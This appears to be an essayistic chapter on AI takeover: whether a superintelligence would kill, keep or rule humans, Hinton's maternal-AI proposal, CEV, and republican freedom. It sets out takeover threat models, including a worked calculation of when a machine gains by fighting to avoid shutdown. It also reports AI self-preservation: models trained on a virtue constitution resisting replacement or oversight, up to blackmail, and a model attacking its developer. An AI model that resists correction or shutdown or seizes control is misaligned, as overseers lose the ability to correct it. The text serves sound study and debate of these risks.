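Dogs flourish, but on human terms. Owners decide whether a dog will have puppies, and breeders, without meaning any harm, have given pugs flat faces that make it hard for many of them to breathe. A machine that was fond of people in this way might breed them to be smaller, calmer or more grateful, and might keep far fewer of them than are alive today. It could keep them indefinitely, though, whereas a machine that valued people for their work would keep them only while they were useful, as farmers did with horses.

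### Would it be too much trouble to kill everyone?

Matthew Barnett, an economics researcher who replied to Yudkowsky, objects that people would fight very hard against a machine that tried to use them for raw materials. The machine would have to weigh the small value of those materials against what it would lose in the fight and by breaking whatever laws and norms other agents upheld, and it might lose less by trading.

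Soares thinks, however, that killing people would be easier than leaving them alive and building a surveillance system that could catch every attempt at a rival superintelligence, while clever people constantly tried to evade it. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, answers that surveillance would take few resources. He says a machine civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to each human without using much energy compared with what the human's body needs.

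Shulman seems to be right about a machine with secure control. It could easily guard people or kill them, so the effort involved would not decide which it did. Both would be much harder for a machine still struggling for control. Such a machine would also have the most reason to kill people, because they could do it real damage. That danger might lead it to bargain, but could equally lead it to release an engineered disease before people had time to react.

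### A tiny price that somebody has to want to pay

If neither usefulness nor resistance protects people for long, their survival depends on whether the machine cares about them slightly, and slight care might be enough because keeping people alive would cost so little. The Earth intercepts only a tiny share of the Sun's light. If *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, the share is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun:

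π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Some people who favour rapid AI development conclude that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone, since the rest of the solar system offers so much more.

Yudkowsky replies that the Earth's share of the Sun's light is like $77 out of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion. Arnault won't necessarily send $77 to anyone who asks. He would do so only if he wanted to, and his wealth would have little to do with it. Likewise, a machine would do slightly better by collecting all the Sun's light than by leaving a gap for the Earth, so a machine indifferent to humans would leave no gap.

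Readers answered that Arnault does give money away, and one put his donations at about $100 million, far more than one part in 2.2 billion of his fortune. Another replied that he chooses the recipients, and that humanity has no better claim on a machine's charity than a random stranger has on his. That comparison goes a little too far, because humanity built the machine and is one of the few possible beneficiaries that already exist. The machine would also have to decide how to treat humanity, whereas Arnault never has to think about the stranger.

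Christiano accepts that a wholly indifferent machine would kill people, but doubts that a machine would be wholly indifferent. He estimates that a machine would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. Most of what it would lose by sparing them would come from slowing its industry enough to keep the Earth habitable, which he thinks would delay it by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving landscapes and honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that a mind with messy, varied preferences would care less about the civilisation that created it.

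Soares answered that his post concerned only machines that did not care about humans at all, and that making a machine care even slightly would be almost as hard as aligning it fully. He thought it moderately likely that a machine would care about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of humans, which he counted as killing them. He compared this to people who want to preserve nature but might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer, after which it might not be nature any more. Christiano replied, in a related exchange, that someone who tries to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will normally try something else.

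Christiano's reply describes a decent person helping an animal. Machines might be less attentive, since a slight preference is easy to override or forget. Claude Mythos 5, for example, seems to have argued itself out of any concern for the developer it attacked in the July 2026 incident. But it was under pressure then, and a machine that already ruled the solar system would have much less reason to look for excuses.

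Even if keeping humans alive takes only a tiny share of a machine's resources, the amount can be large, because a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy. In reply to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), one reader suggested figures of 1,000 points for every star a machine reaches and 1 point for every human life. A machine with those values would give up at most 8 million stars to save 8 billion people, so it would let them die if saving them delayed its expansion enough to lose a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Slight care for people would be enough only if they made up a meaningful fraction of everything the machine values, or if it cared little about one more galaxy once it had a billion.

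### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would, on average, kill about half of the people now living, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. He explains his reasoning in the Redwood Research notes, which he warns are a low-effort treatment of a very speculative subject.

| Cause of death after an AI takeover | Deaths short of extinction, or including it | Chance of extinction |
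|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion makes the Earth uninhabitable | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The machines want people dead or drastically altered | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | a quarter of people die on average | 5% |

Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die in the cases without extinction, and these cases account for roughly half of the deaths in his average. He counts people as dead if the machines alter their minds so drastically, without informed consent, that they become someone else. Sledge, the inventor in "With Folded Hands" who ends up cheerful after brain surgery, would probably count as dead under this definition.

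The estimate for industrial expansion depends mostly on whether the machines would care even slightly about keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a small motive to do so, including motives from trade with other powers. He gives a 20 percent chance that such a motive would fail, because the machines might be impatient, might be racing one another, or might never get round to something so unimportant to them. That leaves a roughly 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

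The same reader who valued stars at 1,000 points thought there was at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that machines would care about people even slightly. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with 12, and changing nothing else, lowers the chance that a small motive saves people to about 10 percent. Nobody has a good method for choosing between 85 and 12, so Greenblatt's overall figures are useful mainly for showing which assumption matters. They don't support much confidence in either survival or extinction.

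### Keeping options open, and fear of being judged

A machine might also spare people as a precaution. Extinction is irreversible, and a machine could not be certain that it would never want living humans, perhaps to study how evolved minds work. If sparing them took a billionth of its resources, a one-in-a-million chance that they would later be worth a thousandth of its resources would be just enough to justify it. Even an indifferent machine would have this reason. But it could keep the option open with fewer resources by storing DNA and brain scans, or by keeping a few hundred people in a shelter, so this is a much stronger reason to preserve the species than to spare most people.

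A machine might also preserve humans because it could meet a civilisation from another star, or a superintelligence that someone else had built, and want to trade with it. Soares considers it plausible that a machine would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens who wanted to revive them. A reader of Yudkowsky's thread suggested that a machine would also worry about its reputation, since an agent that had killed its own makers might look like a dangerous partner. It could take the machine millions of years to make sure that nobody was watching.

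It isn't clear that anyone would hold killing humans against the machine. Another reader answered that a superintelligence would see humans as a type of rock, unable to negotiate, and that no trading partner takes offence at how rocks are treated. The machine's prospective partners might also have killed their own makers. Still, sparing people would take very few of the machine's resources and would protect it in case those partners had spared theirs.

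*Epistle to the successor* gives reasons of this sort in an open letter asking a future AI to spare humanity. It tries to avoid arguments that would appeal only to humans, and it was written in the hope that it would end up in AI training data. The paper acknowledges that the project is probably quixotic. A letter can inform a machine of reasons it had overlooked, but it cannot make the machine patient or uncertain.

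### Leaving Earth

Machines might cooperate with people at first and then escape human control by leaving the Earth, without needing to fight over it. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that predictions of conflict usually treat the Earth as the only place worth controlling. Machines don't need air or mild temperatures, and Mars has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and metals. Potapov thinks advanced robots could build an independent industry there over several decades or a century. Until then they would depend on factories on Earth for precision parts, so attacking people would cut off their own supplies.

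Potapov describes the effect in words, building on a model by Denis Saklakov in which a machine can accept a one-time loss to end the risk that people shut it down. A simple numerical version shows how much difference the exit could make. Suppose a machine gains 1 unit a year, has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 2 percent chance of shutdown each year. Staying under human control is worth about 34 units to it and freedom from shutdown is worth 100, so it should fight if it would lose less than 66 units by fighting. Now suppose that if it survives 20 years of cooperation, it will be off the planet and safe from shutdown. Cooperating is then worth about 70 units, and it should fight only if it would lose less than 30.

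This is a reason to expect fewer deaths in the takeover, provided people let the machines build their base in space. Potapov admits that people might not trust the machines enough to allow it. Potapov also makes clear that the argument does not show that the machines would treat people well once they were independent. The machines would no longer fear people, but they would no longer need them either. Leaving the Earth's surface would not end the conflict over sunlight, because machines that built collectors around the Sun could still darken the planet, though people might govern themselves for centuries before that happened.

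### Between extinction and good treatment

The differences between outcomes short of extinction are enormous for people but would hardly affect the machine. The bodies of 8 billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A real food supply would need more than that, but the figure gives an idea of the gap between keeping everyone barely alive and leaving them the whole planet. Both would be negligible to a machine with the Sun's entire output. Greenblatt notes that a machine with only a slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and put the survivors in a shelter, although leaving them the oceans would take very little more of its resources.

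Harsh rule for profit is probably the least stable of these outcomes. An indifferent machine would exploit people only while they were more profitable than their replacements, and a superintelligence would keep improving the replacements. It might rule people for decades, as Thompson's autocrat does, but to rule them for thousands of years it would almost certainly have to want humans to exist or see lasting value in keeping some in reserve. Its purpose in keeping them would then matter more than the resources it was willing to use. A machine that wanted only to preserve the species would be satisfied with a thousand people in a shelter, but one that wanted people to live as they chose would not.

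## What a machine would have to want in order to rule humans well

Wanting people to live as they choose is only one of the motives that writers call benevolent. A machine could also want to do what people tell it, give them what they prefer, make their lives go well or keep them from harm. All five motives would usually lead to the same conduct, because people ask for, prefer and benefit from food, health and company. They would lead to different conduct when somebody wants to do something dangerous.

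Suppose that Nora, a healthy and experienced climber of sixty, wants to climb a mountain alone by a route that kills one in 25 of those who try it. She could otherwise expect to live another 25 years, so the attempt would shorten her life by one year on average. A machine could help her, warn her or keep her at home.

### Five kinds of benevolence

Even an obedient machine would have to work out what people mean by their instructions. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave an example in September 2026, as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. A moderately intelligent agent told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might get rid of people, he said, but a really smart one would realise that people gave the order because they wanted a better world to live in. Intelligence helps a machine understand what people meant,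 but the machine must also want to do it.

A machine that only obeyed would be a servant, and whoever it obeyed first would rule. If Nora tells the machine to help her and her government tells it to stop her, the machine must rank them, and whichever it ranks first governs Nora.

If the machine wants to satisfy Nora's preferences, it has to decide which ones. She wants to reach the summit and also to see her grandchildren grow up, and what she wants in her kitchen may differ from what she will want in a freezing tent. The machine could also change her preferences, which can be easier than satisfying them. After some skilful conversation, Nora might want to take up gardening instead, which the machine could provide at no risk. People under such a ruler could get everything they wanted and gradually come to want whatever was easiest to supply.

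A machine that promotes welfare would let Nora go if the joy and pride the climb would add to the rest of her life were worth more than the lost year, and otherwise it would stop her, whatever she said. Its decision would depend on its theory of welfare. If it counted only pleasure, it might offer her a convincing simulation of the mountain. If it valued achievement highly, it might push people to climb mountains when they would rather stay at home.

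A machine that only wanted to protect people from harm would forbid a dangerous climb, and it would have no obvious reason to allow motorcycles, kitchen knives or love affairs, which also hurt people. In Williamson's "With Folded Hands", humanoids built to guard people from harm end up forbidding almost anything that carries a risk.

The remaining machine respects choices. It would tell Nora that a warm spell had loosened the ice, offer her a radio and let her go. It might still stop her if she had misread the map. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes this exception for a man about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. Once he knows about the danger, he may decide for himself whether to cross. Some people would die whom this machine could easily have saved.

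Even this motive leaves the machine with a dangerous amount of discretion, because it would have to decide who was competent to choose. Most people would stop a nine-year-old from trying Nora's route, and perhaps a climber who was drunk or had lost a husband that week. A superintelligence might judge every adult incompetent by its own standards and overrule them all, while sincerely believing that it respected people's choices.

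Overruling people for their own good is paternalism. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should actively promote human flourishing, and discusses how to do this without paternalism. It distinguishes guidance that people have consented to from goals that somebody else defines or enforces for them. Climbers often set a time at which they will turn back, because they know they judge badly near a summit. If Nora asked the machine to turn her back at two o'clock even if she pleaded to go on, it would be enforcing her own decision. The arrangement remains consensual only if she can cancel it before the next climb.

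### Hinton's maternal machines

Hinton made the best-known suggestion for how a machine could have power over people and still treat them well. In July 2025 he told the podcast One Decision (*The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, 2025) that he saw no chance of stopping AI development, and that the only hope was to make a superintelligence benevolent. He compared people to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who must be sure it will not want to kill them when it grows up.

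On 12 August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he suggested how. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'* quotes his slogan, "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants". According to Egan, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, he wanted researchers to build "maternal instincts" into AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

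1. AI systems will become much more intelligent than people.
2. Intelligent agents will try to stay alive and to gain control, because both help them reach their goals.
3. People cannot keep such agents submissive, because the agents will find ways around any restraint.
4. A baby controls its more intelligent mother, and no other case of this kind is known.
5. Researchers should therefore give AI the motive that makes a mother respond to her baby.

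Geoffrey Hinton later developed the idea at a conference in Toronto, where he said that AIs should care more about people than about themselves, and that only such AIs would protect people from rogue ones (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*). He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

The second step is the instrumental convergence argument and has the same strengths and weaknesses. The third is plausible for a superintelligence with its own industry, but it applies only to machines that want to escape, since a machine that wanted to defer to people would not need restraining. Hinton's argument therefore rules out control by force but not a machine that serves people willingly, and maternal care is not the only motive that could take the place of force.

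The fourth step is the weakest. A mother acts on her own motive, and the baby benefits from it. The baby seems to control her when it cries at three in the morning and she feeds it. But if it cries at the sight of a vaccination needle, it still gets the injection, because the mother prevails when they disagree about something important. A baby whose mother lacks the motive may get nothing by crying.

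People in the baby's position would therefore be subordinate even to an excellent mother. Hinton seems to accept this. *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) quotes him as saying "an assistant is someone you can fire" but "you can't fire your mother". In the interview Ma describes, he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done".

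### Would a mother's care transfer?

Maternal care evolved because children carry their mother's genes, but people are not a machine's offspring. Care can sometimes extend beyond the family. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, pointed out in a reply to Hinton that humans and many other species also protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures of other species, even some they might otherwise eat. Which creatures receive this care can be arbitrary, since many people who love dogs also eat pigs.

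A mother's control over her children also shrinks as they grow up. She pulls her three-year-old away from the stairs, but if her daughter is sixty and wants to climb a mountain, she can only phone and worry. Both responses are maternal, so calling a machine "maternal" does not settle how it should treat Nora. Hinton compares people to babies, and on one of his slides in Toronto he expressed the hope that AI would want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". If people never catch up with the machine, it may never stop deciding for them.

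*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the related danger that a machine doing everything for people could spoil them and make them passive. The writer Brian Christian has described this as a distorted form of caregiving. The paper also observes that care is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations too. Instructing a machine to care would therefore not settle what it should care about or how.

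Nobody yet knows how to instil even a rough version of these motives, as Hinton said in Las Vegas. He told One Decision that developers' control over a neural network is more like control over a child than over ordinary software. He said setting a good example is the most important part of raising a child, but chatbots learn from everything on the web, including the diaries of serial killers.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) begins to define the requirement. The machine must put care before its own reward, so that no gain, however large, justifies crossing a boundary. A heavy penalty would not be enough. If the machine lost 1,000 points for harming Nora, a project worth 1,001 would still justify harming her. The paper also argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother, first learning care from people and later refining it.

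Such a boundary could forbid the machine to harm Nora, which would still let her climb, or it could require the machine to put preventing harm to her above everything else. Under the second rule, the machine would stop her from climbing and go on removing ever smaller risks from her life. Asimov's First Law contains both rules, and the second led his Machines to govern the world.

### Replies to Hinton

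LeCun called the proposal a simplified version of his own, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. His "objective-driven AI" can act only to achieve the goals people give it, within built-in guardrails. These include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares the guardrails to animal instincts.

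Subservience would lead the machine to pack Nora's rope, but empathy might lead it to hide the rope, so LeCun's design would have to rank the two. It would also have to define empathy well. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a passage from his earlier work that suggests motivating empathy by making the system value "perceiving joy in nearby humans". A machine with that drive could satisfy it by keeping cheerful people nearby or by giving them drugs, and Nora's joy on a distant summit might not count.

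Egan reports that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN that maternal AI was "the wrong way to frame it" and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. No human, she said, should be asked to give up dignity or choose to do so. Li is objecting to maternal AI as a goal, but Hinton argues for it based on which outcomes he thinks people can get. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said at the same conference. That leaves out the option of not building such a machine. Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but he considers more powerful AI inevitable. If he is right, Li still needs to explain what would protect human agency from machines that could override it.

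Boran finds the metaphor sexist because it treats self-sacrifice as natural for women, and she would rather have governance and accountability than artificial mothers. She also reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal instincts depend on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. His objection matters less if a machine can behave caringly without a mother's feelings. But imitated care is of little use if it stops when the incentives change, and nobody can yet tell in advance whether it would stop.

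### Whose wishes should count?

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid both blind obedience and imposed kindness in a 2004 essay, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". He proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would fulfill his request without getting him what he wants.

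"Extrapolated" means the machine works out how a person's wishes would change with more knowledge and thought. Yudkowsky saw that this could go wrong if the prediction was too uncertain, if the person's wishes contradicted one another, or if the result was so far from the person's present views that nobody could explain it to them. "Coherent" means the machine acts only where the extrapolated wishes of humanity strongly agree. He wanted blocking an action to require less agreement than authorising one.

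In Nora's case, the method might find that nearly everyone agrees somebody should warn her about loose ice, but that there is no agreement about whether to stop her after the warning. The machine would then warn her and do nothing more. It would not impose a particular theory of the good life or give special weight to its programmers' opinions about mountaineering.

One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny. He meant the procedure as a starting point rather than a permanent guardian. It would determine what arrangement people would want, and that arrangement could then replace it. He also considered letting a human judge inspect the outcome and veto it.

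The procedure cannot guarantee that aim, because people's extrapolated wishes might favour a guardian. Those wishes might also agree on little, or depend on the order in which the imagined people heard the arguments. People would also find it very hard to check the answer. If a machine told Nora that a wiser Nora would stay at home, she could not ask the wiser Nora whether this was true. In practice, the machine would have the final say unless people could reject its account of what they really wanted.

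### Self-respect and obedience

People could protect themselves against a mistaken guardian by making it accept correction, but a machine of good character might resist. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested for this conflict by training language models on three constitutions. The virtuous constitution draws on Aristotle's ethics and combines honesty and justice with autonomy, dignity and the pursuit of excellence. The subordinate one draws on his account of the natural slave, and its principles are to accept goals from human authorities, obey them and care for humanity. The third is a generic list of principles for a helpful and harmless assistant.

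In the basic version of the training, a model answered harmful requests, such as how to steal a grandfather's wallet. Another model criticised and rewrote the answers to fit one of the constitutions, and the researchers trained on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. Before this training, the small model they started from, Mistral-7B, gave unsafe answers to 96 percent of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, and risky answers to 64.7 percent of questions about power and autonomy. They repeated the main comparisons with larger models.

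| Test | What counted as risky or unsafe | Which model did worse |
|---|---|---|
| 779 statements in 13 categories | endorsing power, self-improvement or freedom from oversight | virtuous |
| 50 conversations under pressure | refusing to give up control, computing power or independence | virtuous |
| 240 simulated office scenarios | acting against a plan to replace or restrict the model | virtuous |
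| HarmBench | helping with weapons, crime, harassment or misinformation | subordinate |
| Simulated jobs with harmful tasks | similar harmful conduct | subordinate |

The researchers also gave the generically trained models further training. Virtuous training increased the risky endorsements without making the models less safe on HarmBench. Subordinate training reduced them but made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. Del Pinal and colleagues think this happens for a principled reason, which is that a model that obeys people against its own judgement will also obey them when they want something wicked. If a jealous rival with the right credentials asked for Nora's rope to be cut, the virtuous machine should refuse and the subordinate one might not. But the virtuous machine would be more likely to object if its makers tried to correct its mistaken belief that Nora must stay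 at home.

Part of the result is unsurprising, because the virtuous constitution prescribes autonomy and self-worth. More strikingly, training on requests about theft and weapons was enough to change the answers about power. The office test is also easy to overinterpret. It counted both blackmail and asking for reconsideration as acting against a decision, but an employee can ask a manager to reconsider without trying to take control. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that their measure concerns autonomy and potential control, and that a virtuous superintelligence might decide to let people flourish.

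The experiment does not show that the conflict is unavoidable. A conscientious objector can refuse to shoot prisoners without resisting arrest. A machine might similarly refuse to do harm but let people switch it off or retrain it. Anthropic seeks a similar combination in the constitution for its Claude models, which describes a wise and virtuous agent that also does not undermine human oversight. The safety of a virtuous machine that accepted retraining would still depend on the people who retrained it.

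### Would the motive last?

In Las Vegas, Hinton argued that caring machines would mostly keep their maternal instinct because they would not want people to die. This applies the argument for goal protection to a benevolent goal. He was less certain by October 2026, when, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would persist in systems able to change their own code.

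Even a very reliable redesign process could lose the motive over many revisions. If each redesign has a 99 percent chance of preserving the motive, and failures are independent, the chance that it survives 100 redesigns is about 37 percent. If each redesign has a 99.99 percent chance, the motive has about a 99 percent chance of surviving 100 redesigns, but only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000. A machine that cared about people would test its successors and discard the failures, which should improve these odds a great deal. But it could catch only the failures it recognised, so a machine that had confused care with safety would approve a successor that made the same mistake.

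A machine that leaves out something people value can do far more harm than one that gives it slightly too little weight. Suppose a society has 100 units of resources to divide between safety, *S*, and adventures such as Nora's, *A*, and that the value of life in it is √(*S* × *A*). An even split gives the best result, 50. If a machine that controlled everything gave safety 10 percent too much weight, it would divide the resources about 52 to 48, and the value would hardly fall. If it left out adventure, it would put all 100 units into safety, and the value would fall to zero.

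The omission could stay hidden while the machine was weak, because people would make up for it with their own resources:

| Units the machine controls and spends on safety | Safety | Adventure | Value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Up to the halfway point, this machine does as much good as one with exactly the right motive, so people could not distinguish the two by testing how well humans live. By the time the difference is obvious, the machine controls most of what people would need to correct it.

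## Would well-kept humans be free?

Even if a machine always had the right motive, people would still be unable to overrule it. In "Friendly AI will still be our master" (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that this inability alone would make them slaves. He starts from the line about pets attributed to Minsky, and says that people who want to make superintelligence friendly have overlooked what is wrong with being a pet. A pet may be free to roam the house, but only while its owner allows it.

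His argument comes down to four premises:

1. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in people's choices.
2. People would have no effective way to contest what it did.
3. Anyone with such power over people dominates them, however kind the motive.
4. People under domination are not free.

The premises about domination and freedom come from Philip Pettit's book *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit says that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the agent to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A tax office and a kidnapper both take people's money under threat, but taxpayers can appeal and vote for a government that taxes them less.

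Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly machine even if it consulted them before every decision. A government must also stop when it fails to convince its citizens, and it ultimately does so because they could overthrow it. Most writers on superintelligence assume that nobody could overthrow one, which is why they put so much effort into making it friendly. Sparrow takes this premise from the writers he is criticising.

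Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to another's power. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence, and to work at pleasing it as dogs work at pleasing their owners. That is doubtful if the machine is truly friendly, because it would look after rude people as well as polite ones. But people could not be certain of this, and few would risk being rude. Lovett and Pettit (2019) say in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that the test shows whether someone has enough protection against an agent already known to have power over them. People who felt at ease only because they trusted the machine's character would still have no protection.

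### A kind owner who never interferes

In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traced his idea of freedom to the Romans, who illustrated it with a slave whose master is kind. Suppose Marcus owns Felix. Felix runs a bakery, chooses his own friends and says whatever he likes about Marcus, who has never stopped him from doing anything and never will.

On the negative view of freedom, usually associated with Isaiah Berlin, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them, so Felix is free. On the republican view he is not, because everything he does depends on someone else's permission. Prospect's *Just Freedom* describes Pettit's more modern example, from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, of a husband who has tremendous power over his wife but denies her nothing. Pettit thinks few people would call her free.

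The two views are closer than these examples suggest. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, defends a negative view that measures freedom by the combinations of things a person can do. In a simplified version, Felix can insult Marcus or keep quiet, and he can keep his bakery or give it up, which makes four combinations. If Marcus would shut the bakery over an insult, Felix can no longer both insult him and keep it, so three combinations remain. The threat therefore reduces Felix's freedom even if he never insults Marcus. If the chance that Marcus would retaliate is only one in a million, Felix has 3.999999 combinations on average and has lost almost no freedom.

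Kramer imagines a mighty recluse who is firmly unwilling to use his strength against anyone. He objects that republicans have to say the recluse severely curtails his neighbours' freedom, although the neighbours never need to adjust their behaviour to him. A perfectly friendly superintelligence would be much like the recluse. On the negative view, Williamson's humanoids would take away nearly all of people's freedom, while the Minds of the Culture would take away hardly any. Republicans would say that both dominate people, though they can agree that life in the Culture is far better.

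Part of what seems wrong with Felix's position is the risk that Marcus might die in debt and his creditors might sell Felix to a mine. Machines need not die or run up debts, so an argument from kind slave owners may overstate what is wrong with being kept by a dependable machine. But even if Marcus were immortal and rich, Felix could only ask for things that a free man could insist on. That seems a real loss, though it is harder to say whether it is a loss of freedom or of something else.

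### A machine that could not want to interfere

Sparrow considers a machine guaranteed never to turn on people because it will never want to. He argues that people would still be at its mercy, because it could turn on them if it did want to. They would be free only if its design made it incapable of wanting to turn on them. He doubts that a mind with such limits would be a genuine agent, or that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also preserve any mistake it had made about people's interests.

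Simpson (2017) notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit normally requires an external check on the powerful, but accepts an internal one if it disables them as a phobia does. A burglar with a paralysing fear of dogs cannot rob a house that has one, even if he wants to. Kindness does not disable anyone in this way, because a kind person who had a change of heart could act on it at once.

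A truly unalterable design seems closer to the phobia. Lovett and Pettit require that people stay protected if the powerful agent's preferences change, and here the relevant preference could not change. But a machine that could never want to harm people might still lock them up for their own good. To leave them free, it would have to be unable to want to override them at all, which would make it their servant. Sparrow's argument therefore holds against a benevolent ruler but not against an incorruptible servant, which may be much harder to build.

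Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, argues that agents who do not know they have the means to interfere lack the power to do so. In theory, a machine could lack power over humans for this reason, but a superintelligence would presumably notice that it had the means.

### Constitutions and rival machines

States also have enormous power over individuals, and republicans do not conclude that every citizen is a slave. Pettit describes three powers that would let a state dominate people, and a remedy for each:

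| Power | What the state could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Corralling | keep people in by force | a right to leave |
| Discriminatory | treat like cases differently | uniform laws, with independent courts |
| Discretionary | impose whatever laws it pleases | elections, lawsuits and protest |

If the remedies work, someone who loses a decision has good reason to regard the loss as tough luck. In Pettit's example, the state picks a person's backyard for a new prison. She may hate the decision, but she can see that the same procedure would have produced it even if no official had anything against her.

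A constitution could give people all these rights against a machine, but the machine might ignore a court that ruled against it. Lovett and Pettit say that citizens control a government partly by being ready to resist its abuses, each knowing that others would join in. If the machine had its own industry and police, even perfectly organised resistance could fail, and the constitution would last only as long as the machine chose to obey it.

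Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion about a superintelligence with a limited mandate. A legislature can delegate to a central bank because it can judge the bank's performance and take back its powers. Both abilities depend on what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Rost tests the limited mandate against six requirements and finds that it fails four for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, by limiting the machine's scope and by making the arrangement more resilient. The other two are that citizens could not follow the machine's reasons and that it would dominate them. Rost thinks these call for new political theory.

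Rost also warns that separate checks would weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the machine. Suppose a court, a parliament and the press each miss one abuse in ten. If their failures are independent, only one abuse in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same experts, who fail to understand one decision in ten, up to one abuse in ten gets past.

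Rival machines could supply the understanding and strength that people lack. According to Lovett and Pettit, some republicans accept that a person's allies can control a powerful agent on that person's behalf. But if the rival machines helped only out of kindness, people would depend on the rivals' goodwill instead. People would be better off if two machines were so evenly matched that human support would decide which one won. They would then have the leverage of a small party in a hung parliament, but could lose it if the two machines made a deal.

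If either arrangement really let people prevail over the machines, they would no longer be subordinate. The premise that subordinate people cannot contest the machines' power is therefore true almost by definition. People can still dispute whether those who are subordinate are unfree, and how bad their condition is.

### Is everybody already unfree?

Thomas Simpson argues that nobody could ever meet Pettit's standard. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could alone. In one version, one master wants to attack and the other two are too kind to join in. The slave is plainly at the mercy of the two kind masters, since either could change their mind. In another version, all three are kind. Simpson says the slave is still dominated, because only the masters' goodwill protects him, and Pettit does not accept goodwill as protection.

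The same is true of anybody who lives among other people. Simpson's real-life case is a Dalit, a member of India's lowest caste group, who draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. Even if every villager has sincerely rejected caste, they could still change their minds and attack him together. The police could protect him, but then somebody has to control the police, and Pettit says the people as a whole should do so. But a people with enough power to control the state could also crush any one citizen. If this is right, republican freedom is impossible, and a superintelligence could not take it away. Carter (2019) makes a related objection to a neighbouring theory in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, arguing that if merely possible constraints count, unfreedom is everywhere.

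Lovett and Pettit reply that a collection of people who might gang up does not yet have the power to do so. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people, any two of whom could overpower her. Two of them have the power to attack her only if they would know of each other's wish to do so and had a plan, such as a place to meet. In a healthy society, strangers don't know this about one another, and asking around would be risky. By contrast, each white customer in a southern American café in the early twentieth century knew that the others would help to throw out a Black customer, so they dominated that customer even on days when they left him in peace.

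The reply also covers the people as a whole. Citizens may be ready to resist an unlawful government without having any way to turn on a random neighbour. Pettit compares them to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. He says domination requires that it be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone, not just possible *that* such an agent will one day exist.

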